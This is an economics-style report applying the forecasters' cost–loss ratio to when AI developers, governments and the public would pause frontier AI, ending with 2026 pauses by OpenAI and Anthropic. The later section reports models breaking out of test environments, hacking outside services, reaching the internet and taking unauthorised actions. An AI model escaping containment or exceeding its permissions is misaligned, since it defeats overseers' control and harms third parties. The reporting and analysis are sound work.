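# When AI Developers, Governments and the Public Would Each Pause: Unequal Costs, Unequal Losses and How to Realign Them

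## What is a cost–loss ratio, and how does it say when to pause?

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt or delay in training, using or releasing the most capable AI models, whoever orders it. Supporters usually fear a catastrophe, such as AI systems slipping out of human control. Opponents point to lost revenue, delayed products and ground lost to a competitor or a rival country. The argument is therefore partly about how to weigh a certain cost against a loss that may never come. Meteorologists developed a simple way to do this for people who have to act on weather forecasts. They divide the cost of a precaution by the loss it would avert to get the cost–loss ratio. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss is higher than that ratio. Developers, governments and citizens face different costs and losses, so the same evidence can justify a pause for one of them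 and not for another.

### Protecting a crop from frost

When fruit trees are in blossom, one cold night could ruin the year's crop. A grower can light heaters in the orchard or leave them off. Heating costs C in fuel and labour whether or not a frost comes. Without heating, the grower loses a crop worth L if there is a frost and nothing if the night is mild.

| | Frost comes | No frost |
|---|---|---|
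| Grower protects the crop | C | C |
| Grower does not protect | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of frost. Protecting costs C for certain. Not protecting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × L. The grower does better to protect when p × L is greater than C, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

protect when p > C/L

Suppose heating costs a grower $4,000 a night, and frost would destroy an unheated crop worth $100,000. The cost–loss ratio is 0.04, so the grower should heat whenever the chance of frost is above 4%. At a 10% chance, leaving the heaters off costs $10,000 on average, while heating costs $4,000. At a 3% chance, leaving them off costs only $3,000 on average, so the grower should not heat.

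With a threshold of 4%, a grower who follows the rule will heat on many nights when no frost comes, but will still save money on average. Over a hundred springs, each with one night that has a 10% chance of frost, heating every time costs $400,000, while never heating costs about $1 million in lost crops, even though some ninety of those nights turn out mild. If protection costs as much as the crop is worth, the ratio is 1 and heating never saves money, even when frost is certain.

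### Where the rule comes from

The idea is about a century old. Liljas and Murphy (1994), in *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*, describe two long-forgotten papers from 1919 and 1922 in which Ångström, a Swedish scientist, characterised users of forecasts by the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk. The rule entered general use in meteorology through J. C. Thompson, an American forecaster, who published on it in 1952 and again, with Glenn Brier, in 1955. Glahn (2004) called these landmark papers. In a later study for NASA, *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, Thompson (1972) cited the 1955 paper for the formal derivation and described C/L as a "critical ratio", with the user advised to protect when the probability of damaging weather is above it and not to protect when the probability is below it.

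Allan Murphy used the model in 1977 to compare the value of different kinds of forecast. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) applied it to the probability forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre makes these forecasts by running its weather model many times from slightly different starting points and counting how many runs produce the event being forecast.

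### One forecast, different right answers

For the question of pausing, the most useful result in this literature concerns a group of people who all receive the same forecast. Their ratios differ, so they ought to do different things with it. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a later lecture paper, collected the few ratios that researchers had estimated for real decisions:

| Decision | Estimated C/L |
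|---|---|
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Protecting drying raisins | 0.03 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
| Gritting winter roads | 0.125 |

Suppose each of these users faces a 10% chance of its own kind of bad weather. The orchardist and the raisin grower should act, the road authority should wait, and some airlines should load the fuel while others should not. All of them believe the forecast, and none has made an error. These estimates are few and come from farming and transport, but they show that cost–loss ratios can differ several-fold between people facing ordinary risks.

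A yes-or-no forecast hides this, because the forecaster has to choose how likely the event must be before saying "yes". Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, pointed out that this choice builds one "average" ratio into a forecast for a whole community. If the forecaster predicts whatever is more likely than not, that ratio is 0.5. The grower above, whose own ratio is 0.04, would then get a forecast of "no frost" on a night with a 40% chance of it, ten times the level at which heating becomes worthwhile.

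Richardson found that one yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead gave users with ratios around 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect foresight, but gave nothing to those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Everyone did better when they instead acted once the ECMWF's probability of rain reached their own ratio. Some of that gain probably came from the extra information in the many model runs, but Richardson also found that a badly chosen threshold could lose much of the benefit. Daniel Wilks, a meteorologist at Cornell University, concludes that forecasters should give probabilities, since this keeps forecasting separate from deciding.

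"It is time to pause" is a yes-or-no forecast in this sense. It combines an estimate of the danger with a judgment about how much danger justifies a pause, so someone with different stakes could accept the estimate and still reject the advice.

### From frost to AI

In the AI version of the table, the bad event is a catastrophe that follows from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement and capability rises faster than people can check or control it. The protective act is a pause. C is what an actor loses by pausing, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened, and L is what the same actor loses if the catastrophe happens because nobody paused. The ratio C/L is the actor's pause threshold.

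The forecast is the difficult part, because no centre issues a daily probability of catastrophe and the available signs are ambiguous. For example, a rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do could be an early stage of a runaway process, or it could be ordinary automation, with people still choosing the direction and catching the errors.

An ambiguous sign can still move a probability. Suppose that an actor starts out believing the chance of catastrophe to be 2%, and judges that faster automation of research is three times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The odds go from 2 against 98 to 6 against 98, and the probability rises to just under 6%. An actor with a threshold of 4% should now pause, having had no reason to before. An actor with a threshold of 10% should carry on. Both have learned the same thing and drawn the same inference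 from it. (The figures are invented, and only the arithmetic carries over to real cases.)

Richardson found that forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, were valuable mainly to users with low cost–loss ratios. The probability of a rare event seldom rises high enough to reach other users' thresholds. If an AI catastrophe is improbable at any given moment, evidence about it is likely to change the behaviour mainly of actors whose thresholds are already low. An actor with a high threshold could see a long series of worrying signs without ever having a reason, by its own standards, to stop.

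The analogy is weakest on the probability. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, and Richardson's rule assumes they have done so. When a reliable forecaster gives 10%, the event happens about one time in ten, and if it doesn't, the forecaster can correct the numbers. Nobody can check a probability of AI catastrophe this way, because there is no series of past cases. The p in the AI table is a judgment, and informed people disagree widely about it. Each of them can still use the rule to work out what their judgment implies, given their stakes, but unlike the grower, they have no assurance that following it will leave them better off over the years.

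### Disagreeing about the odds and disagreeing about the stakes

Two people can therefore differ over a pause for two separate reasons. They may have different probabilities, or they may have different ratios.

Suppose first that both have a ratio of 5%, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 10%. They disagree about the world, and if better evidence brought their probabilities together, they would want the same thing.

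Now suppose that both put the chance at 3%, but one has a ratio of 1% and the other a ratio of 10%. The first should want a pause and the second should not, even though they agree about the risk. New evidence would settle the dispute only if it moved their shared estimate above 10%, where both would pause, or below 1%, where neither would. The further apart the ratios, the wider the range of estimates over which they disagree about pausing.

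Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer disagrees with its critics about probability or about stakes. A developer that keeps training its next model shows only that its p is below its C/L. It may think the danger is remote, or it may think the danger is considerable but have a great deal to lose by stopping. Its public statements may not help much, since an actor with a high ratio has a motive to quote a low probability. The most direct test is to ask whether the developer would still continue if a critic's probability were correct. If it would, the developer and the critic disagree about stakes.

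Much of the public argument about AI risk concerns p, the probability of a catastrophe. This report examines the other term, C/L, and why it differs between AI developers, governments and the public. A developer that bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe, for instance, will have a higher ratio than the public as a whole.

### What the simple model assumes

The simple model assumes that the actor decides once, that pausing protects the actor completely, and that the actor can put costs and losses on a single scale. None of these assumptions holds exactly for AI, and the rule changes when they fail.

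Growers decide repeatedly whether to protect their crops. *Value of Weather Information*, a study of how fruit growers in the Yakima Valley of Washington State used frost forecasts, compared their actual procedures with an earlier model in which the decision recurs. When a decision recurs, waiting becomes a third option. Suppose the grower with the 10% forecast knows that a later bulletin will settle the question, and that emergency heating at that point would cost $10,000 instead of $4,000. Waiting costs $1,000 on average, because there is a one-in-ten chance of paying the $10,000, so it is better than heating now. But if the later bulletin comes too late for the heaters to help, waiting is the same as not protecting the crop. Much of the argument between pausing now and pausing "when the evidence is clearer" depends on whether a clear warning would leave time to act, which seems least likely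 for recursive self-improvement.

Another difficulty is that Carter describes the rule as one for repeated operations, where it keeps total expense lowest over the long run. An operator with little capital may not survive that long, and Carter notes that such an operator would sensibly protect more often than the rule requires. A civilisation facing a catastrophe it could not recover from seems to be in the same position. That is a reason to pause at a probability below the simple ratio, unless the actor has already allowed for irreversibility when setting L, since it should not be counted twice.

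The second assumption fails when a pause lowers the danger without removing it. In that case, only the loss that the pause prevents counts. In Thompson's study, a survey put weather losses in the United States at about $12.7 billion a year, of which good warnings could have averted about $5.3 billion. If a pause removes a fraction r of the risk, the rule becomes p > C/(r × L). An actor with a ratio of 4% whose pause would remove only a quarter of the danger should wait until the probability passes 16%. A pause may remove only part of the risk if rivals ignore it.

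The third assumption looks the most fragile, because few people would put a price on a catastrophe that kills millions. Richardson answers that the user needs only preferences, not prices. The best outcome, with no cost and no catastrophe, gets a value of 1, and the worst gets 0. The actor then says how likely the worst outcome would have to be before they would rather accept the certain cost of protection. That probability is the threshold. For someone who cares only about average expense, it equals C/L. Someone who dreads the large loss will choose a lower threshold, and Richardson thinks most people would probably do this.

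The method needs a ratio above zero. Anyone who treats the loss as infinite has a ratio of zero and should pause at the slightest suspicion of danger, whatever the cost and for as long as the suspicion lasts. Some people may hold that view about human extinction, though very few of them act on it when deciding whether to accept small risks of death to themselves and others.

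## Why does bearing only part of a catastrophe raise a developer's threshold for pausing?

When an AI developer pauses, it bears only part of the cost, and its customers and the wider economy bear the rest. It would also bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe caused by its failure to pause. Economists call these effects on other people externalities. Ignoring other people's losses in a catastrophe makes the developer pause too late, while ignoring their costs from a pause makes it pause too early. Whether it pauses too late or too early overall depends on which it ignores more.

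### Comparing the two shares

Let C and L now stand for the pause cost and the catastrophic loss of society as a whole, so that C/L is the social threshold. Suppose that a developer bears a share a of the cost and a share b of the loss. Its own cost is a × C and its own loss is b × L, which gives

private threshold = (a × C) / (b × L) = (a/b) × social threshold

If a and b are equal, they cancel, so a developer that bears a thousandth of both the cost and the loss should still pause at the same probability as society. If it bears 10% of the cost and 1% of the loss, its threshold is ten times society's and it pauses too late. If it bears 1% of the cost and 10% of the loss, its threshold is a tenth of society's and it pauses too early, giving up benefits other people would have enjoyed to avoid a risk that was worth running for society as a whole.

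A developer pauses too late only when a exceeds b. Critics often point out, correctly, that AI companies would not bear the full loss from a catastrophe, but this shows only that b is below 1.

### An illustrative example

These figures are invented, and later sections reuse them. A pause would cost society $1 trillion in delayed benefits. A catastrophe would cost it $1,000 trillion, which is about eight years of world output and probably an underestimate for a disaster that killed a large part of humanity. The developer is worth $1 trillion and can lose no more than that. A pause would cost it $50 billion, of which $40 billion is business lost to rivals.

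| | Society | Developer | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause cost | $1 trillion | $50 billion | a = 5% |
| Catastrophic loss | $1,000 trillion | $1 trillion | b = 0.1% |
| Pause threshold | 0.1% | 5% | a/b = 50 |

Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Carrying on costs society $10 trillion on average, while pausing costs it $1 trillion, so society should pause. For the developer, carrying on costs $10 billion on average and pausing costs $50 billion, so it should carry on. This saves the developer $40 billion on average but leaves society $9 trillion worse off. The same conflict exists at every probability between 0.1% and 5%. At 1%, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe follows, in which case the developer will appear to have been right.

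### Business lost to rivals

While a developer pauses, some of its customers buy from a competitor instead, and some of its researchers and investors may leave. The competitor gains the business the developer loses, so society loses little apart from any difference in quality between the two products.

In the example, the other $10 billion of the developer's cost is a loss that no competitor recovers, such as idle computing capacity. If that were the whole cost, the developer's threshold would be $10 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 1%, which is still ten times the social threshold. Business lost to rivals therefore accounts for a factor of five in the gap, and the remaining factor of ten comes from the developer bearing only a small part of the catastrophe's losses.

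*a* is strictly a ratio and can be larger than 1, because the competitor's gain cancels this part of the cost for society. Suppose one of several similar developers delays a model by a month, and customers hardly notice because they can switch to a competitor. The delay might cost the developer $5 billion and society only $1 billion, so *a* would be 5.

The $1 trillion in the example better fits a pause by most of the industry than a pause by one company. If a single developer stopped and rivals served its customers, society's cost would be lower and the gap between the two thresholds wider. A lone pause would also remove less of the danger, but that raises both thresholds in the same proportion, so the relative gap stays the same. Race models cover the further effects of competition when each developer is also guessing what the others will do.

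### Why a company cannot lose more than it has

The developer can lose no more than its own value because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Limited liability protects its shareholders, who can lose their investment but not their personal assets. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it has caused.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the threat of damages deters people too little when their assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because either would bankrupt them. Shavell distinguished two consequences. First, people take part in risky activities too often. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions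 of dollars of damage, because it would have only its $100 million to lose. Second, having built the plant, the utility may spend too little on making it safe.

Shavell's model of safety spending is close to the cost–loss rule. The right amount of care minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, makes the same calculation but counts its own assets instead of the harm. Shavell proved that it takes no care if its assets are below a certain threshold, and that above the threshold it takes more care as its assets grow.

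For an AI developer, the risky activity is training or releasing a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached), and care includes testing and security. A pause temporarily stops the activity, though a developer may use the time to take more care. Shavell's injurer would bear 30% of the harm in the $100,000 accident, while the developer in the example would bear 0.1%, even though it is one of the most valuable companies in the world.

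As a developer grows in value, it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which increases b, but it usually also has more business at stake in a pause, which increases a. When the most a developer can lose is its own value, its threshold is the fraction of that value that a pause would cost. If a and b both double, a 5% threshold stays at 5%.

The $1 trillion is also a maximum. A developer loses everything only if the catastrophe ruins it, through a court judgment or the collapse of the economy it sells to. In disasters short of collapse, its loss depends largely on whether anyone can show who caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 30 writers with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, treats this as a market failure. According to the report, companies have less reason to invest in safety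 when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Its example is a system that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent, where the harm to the victim is not part of the cost of developing the product.

Bengio and colleagues also think it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread across model developers, the companies that build applications on the models or deploy them, and users. Each of these problems makes b smaller. They also describe the pressure on a, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They say that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between private and social incentives, and they do not estimate its size. Their account of market failure covers harms that developers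 do not bear but leaves out benefits they do not capture.

However, judgment-proof parties can sometimes take too much care, because a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions look cheaper to it than they are. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this never happens when care reduces only the size of an accident, not its probability. Pausing mainly reduces the probability, so the effect is possible in principle, but it is small when the probability is low. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the effect makes a pause look at most 5% cheaper to the developer, which would lower its threshold from 5% to no less than 4.75%.

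### The people who decide

A founder or employee who expects an AI catastrophe to kill people has to count their own life and their children's lives among the losses, which raises b above the value calculated from the company's balance sheet alone.

Suppose an employee of the developer in the example owns $2 million of its shares and values their own and their family's survival at $20 million, meaning they would give up money at that rate to reduce the risk. A pause that lowers the company's value by 5% would cost this employee $100,000, while a catastrophe would cost them $22 million in shares and lives. Their threshold for pausing is therefore $100,000 divided by $22 million, or about 0.45%, which is one-eleventh of the company's.

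The same calculation gives a different result for a founder with $20 billion of shares. The founder would lose $1 billion in a pause and $20 billion in a catastrophe. Adding $20 million for the family's lives barely changes the second figure, so the threshold stays near 5%. The founder would have to value those lives at $980 billion to reach society's threshold. On these figures, personal danger lowers the threshold least for the people with the most authority.

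That conclusion assumes that every dollar matters equally to its owner, which is doubtful for someone with $20 billion. Losing $1 billion would probably change nothing in the founder's daily life, whereas a catastrophe would end it. A founder who thinks this way might have a threshold far below the company's. But some founders may care a great deal about being the first to build a powerful system, and a pause would hurt them by more than its effect on the share price. We can't tell from the arithmetic which motive is stronger, and companies' actual behavior when they paused is better evidence.

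Some shareholders also stand to lose more than their stake in one developer. An investor who owns a little of every large company would lose all of it in a global catastrophe. If one developer paused and lost business to rivals, that investor would recover part of the loss through shares in the rivals. Such an investor should want the developer to pause sooner than the developer's own profits would suggest. It seems unlikely that many of these investors press for this, since each holds a small part of each company and would have to persuade its managers to accept a loss.

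### The benefits that developers do not capture

There is also a good argument that developers might pause too soon. When a new technology succeeds, most of the value goes to the people who use it, through lower prices and better products. A developer that pauses loses its own profits but does not bear the losses of users who have to wait, so its share of the cost of pausing, a, is small. If a is small enough, the developer's threshold will be lower than society's even if the developer bears only a little of the catastrophe.

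The standard estimate of the share of an innovation's value that innovators capture comes from Yale economist William Nordhaus, who studied innovation and profits in the United States after the Second World War. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, reported his finding as 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation (roughly, the value of innovations to society above the cost of producing them). *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for a figure of around 3%.

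Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern for AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They calculated that the average user would need about $124 a month, although half of users would accept about $11. Multiplied by some 115 million users, the average gives a benefit to American consumers of $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for these tools in 2025. Even if all of it had come from the United States, the companies would have received only about 8% of the total of consumer benefit and company revenue. Slides by Collis put consumers' share for 2024 at about 93%.

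These figures are rough. The survey asked about a hypothetical offer, and the average depends heavily on a minority of users who value the tools highly. Counting profit instead of revenue would lower the companies' share below 8%, but including what businesses pay would raise it.

The survey also measured the value of having the tools at all, but a pause in training or release normally leaves existing models available, so users lose only the improvement they would otherwise have had. Between July 2025 and March 2026 the average value per user rose by $26.50 a month, or roughly $37 billion a year across all 115 million users. Better models may explain only part of that rise, since people also learn to use a tool over time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a later wave of the survey, in which value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026. A short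 pause may therefore cost consumers much less than the headline figure, though it could also delay gains in science and industry that a survey of chatbot users would not detect.

Even allowing for this objection and leaving out business lost to rivals, the developer's threshold in the example would still be ten times society's. The developer's remaining pause cost is $10 billion, which is 1% of society's $1 trillion. That is already less than the share Nordhaus estimated for innovators as a group, as one would expect for one developer among several. For the developer to have the same threshold as society, its whole pause cost, including business lost to rivals, would have to be $1 billion.

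| Version of the example | Developer's pause cost | Developer's loss | Developer's threshold | Compared with society's 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $50 billion | $1 trillion | 5% | 50 times higher |
| No business lost to rivals | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% | 10 times higher |
| Break-even | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1% | The same |
| Very cheap pause | $0.5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.05% | Half |
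| Developer bears the whole loss | $50 billion | $1,000 trillion | 0.005% | 20 times lower |

If a pause cost the developer $0.5 billion, it would pause at probabilities of catastrophe between 0.05% and 0.1%, where society would do better to carry on. A cost of $1 billion or less is at most a thousandth of the company's value. That seems plausible for a brief delay to one product, but it is hard to believe for a halt lasting months while competitors keep selling. For those longer pauses, the objection narrows the gap between the developer's threshold and society's but does not reverse it.

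The last row shows that a developer can also bear too much of the loss. If it bore the entire $1,000 trillion but only 5% of what a pause costs society, it would pause at risks that society should accept. Its threshold would be correct if it bore 5% of the loss, or $50 trillion. No company has assets on that scale, which is a problem for any liability rule.

The objection is stronger for smaller disasters. Suppose an accident would cost society $5 trillion and would still destroy the developer. If a pause costs society $1 trillion, the social threshold is 20%. The developer's threshold is still 5%, so it would be too cautious. The two thresholds are equal when the accident costs society $20 trillion. From society's point of view, a developer could therefore be too careful about smaller accidents that threaten its survival and not nearly careful enough about larger catastrophes. Outsiders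 could learn little about how it would handle the larger risks from a good record on the smaller ones.

The objection is also weak because a developer decides based on the profits it expects, which may differ from those it will get. According to Cafe Hayek, Nordhaus suggested that innovators may work for so little because they are too optimistic. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of his study, adds that part of the bubble in technology shares may have arisen because investors overestimated how much of the gain companies could keep. If a developer expects to capture 20% of the value it creates but will capture only 2%, it will treat a pause as ten times as costly as it is. Nordhaus's average would then be accurate for the industry but a poor guide to the developer's decision.

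### A model of transformative technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a formal model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology that promises faster growth but might turn out to have disastrous uses. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives at an unpredictable time, and sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become. Some of them can switch back and avoid the harm, but others cannot.

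Before a disaster, a sector should switch only when the extra output it would gain in a year is greater than the expected loss for that year. This can be written as a cost–loss rule:

wait while h > G/K

G is the extra output that the sector gives up by waiting a year, and K is what society loses if disaster strikes when the sector cannot switch back. The yearly chance of that happening, h, is the product of three probabilities. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, a 5% chance each year that disaster strikes if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back, so h is 0.5% a year. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms too.

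In this model, a year's delay loses very little at first, because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Waiting also brings information, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. With the model's figures, the 20% probability of danger falls to about 8% after twenty quiet years and about 3% after forty. The best path is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least harm, then in others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, it takes about 40 years before every sector should have switched.

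If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, it takes almost 60 years. A technology that promises more growth should spread more slowly, on the assumption that its potential damage grows along with its capability. In the appendix to a 2023 draft, Acemoglu and Lensman held the damage constant instead and found that adoption should be much quicker, and quicker still with faster growth. They defend the original assumption for AI by arguing that a system that writes better will also produce more harmful disinformation. The assumption seems even more plausible for loss of control, since a more capable system would be harder to stop.

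Acemoglu and Lensman then let private firms decide when to switch. A firm in the model keeps all of its output as profit but bears only part of the damage, so it uses the same rule with a smaller K and switches earlier. In their illustration, the firm's damage is the square root of society's, with both measured as multiples of the sector's output. In the most dangerous sector, society would lose five times the sector's output and the firm only about 2.2 times. Under the rule for the slower-growing technology, these figures mean the firm switches after about 30 years, when it should wait about 43.

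Firms in different sectors may also adopt the new technology in the wrong order. In the paper's example, disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Such a sector could be among the first to adopt when it ought to be among the last. Taxing each sector by the difference between its expected social and private damage would correct both problems, but a single tax rate for the whole economy could not change the order.

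Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms keep all of the gains (a = 1) but bear only part of the damage (b < 1). Firms in their model adopt too fast because of that assumption, so the result can't be used to answer the objection that developers capture little of the benefit. If firms in the model kept 3% of the gains and bore 10% of the damage, they would adopt too slowly. The model does offer an account of how much delay can be worthwhile for society when the damage is large and hard to undo. They call it a first attempt and advise readers to interpret it with caution.

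In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate however many sectors use it, so the model supports delaying release and use more directly than halting training. Information about the danger also arrives at the same rate in the model, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might in reality teach people how to use it safely, which would be a reason to try it in a few sectors first. If most of the learning came from use, a complete pause would stop most of it, and there would be less to gain from waiting.

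## What have pauses cost AI companies, and why have some paused anyway?

The hypothetical developer in the previous section would lose 5% of its value in a pause, so it should continue at any probability of catastrophe below 5%. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each paused more than once, in every case by its own decision.

| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
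|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | About four months | Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | A break-in by its own models, and the hacking ability of a new one |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 |
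| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, by Anthropic's account |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to build the next | 14 days per model | No incident, by Anthropic's account |

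### OpenAI's pauses

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It then halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release.

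OpenAI gave a second reason for the halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The halt lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs continued throughout.

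OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It quantified only the computing power used by the new monitoring, which is roughly 20% of that used by the model activity being monitored. OpenAI will keep using that extra computing power long after the pause.

The September pause was shorter and broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, after making repairs. Two months later, OpenAI said the pause had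 come at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), but it gave no figure.

On 28 September, while that pause was under way, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the release had been due in October. By early December, thezvi's blog post *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, though less useful than its predecessor in many ways. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost about two months on one update, and customers could still use the original GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

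### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's longest delay was to Mythos, which it held back from general release between February and June but let selected partners use to find and close security holes. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by the blog techtrenches.dev. This is the largest loss from a pause that either company has described. Even so, Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup while most users were still waiting for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale.

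In the same month that the delay began, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve, had included a pledge to stop development if those safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy's appendix, as quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong short story *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, requires a company with a lead to delay "as needed" until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up the lead.

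*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks during the summer. The pause followed two incidents and overlapped with OpenAI's own slowdown. A company loses less by pausing when its nearest rival has also paused. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows and nobody may overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement.

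The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was different because, he said, no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

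Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller research projects were still running and would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These transfers could cost it more than the delay if they outlast it.

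Amodei announced two other restrictions. Anthropic would hold back the general release of new advanced models while its protections caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training each model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable, though safety, security and alignment research are exempt. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment that Amodei regards as a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement.

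### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first file a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, and 93 of the 335 pages cover risks. As techtrenches.dev noticed, Anthropic disclosed in it that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of the weights. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

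Anthropic explained in an earlier draft of its IPO filing why a delay is expensive. It said that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that a constant succession of releases is "inherent" to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It described safety work as resource-intensive and its financial return as uncertain. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

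The prospectus also describes the losses from not pausing. Anthropic said that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that a serious incident at any AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. Anthropic can do little to prevent a rival's incident by pausing alone, so it has a reason to want other companies to be careful.

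Companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of Anthropic's list is little guide to how likely the company thinks any of them is. The filing's emphasis may reveal more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by thezvi, concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it did not intend to slow the frontier alone. Five weeks later, Amodei (2026) claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "at many points" Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The filing was written for investors and the essay for the public, and both are compatible with a company that accepts some costs for safety but prefers not to draw shareholders' attention to them.

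### Why the share price proves little

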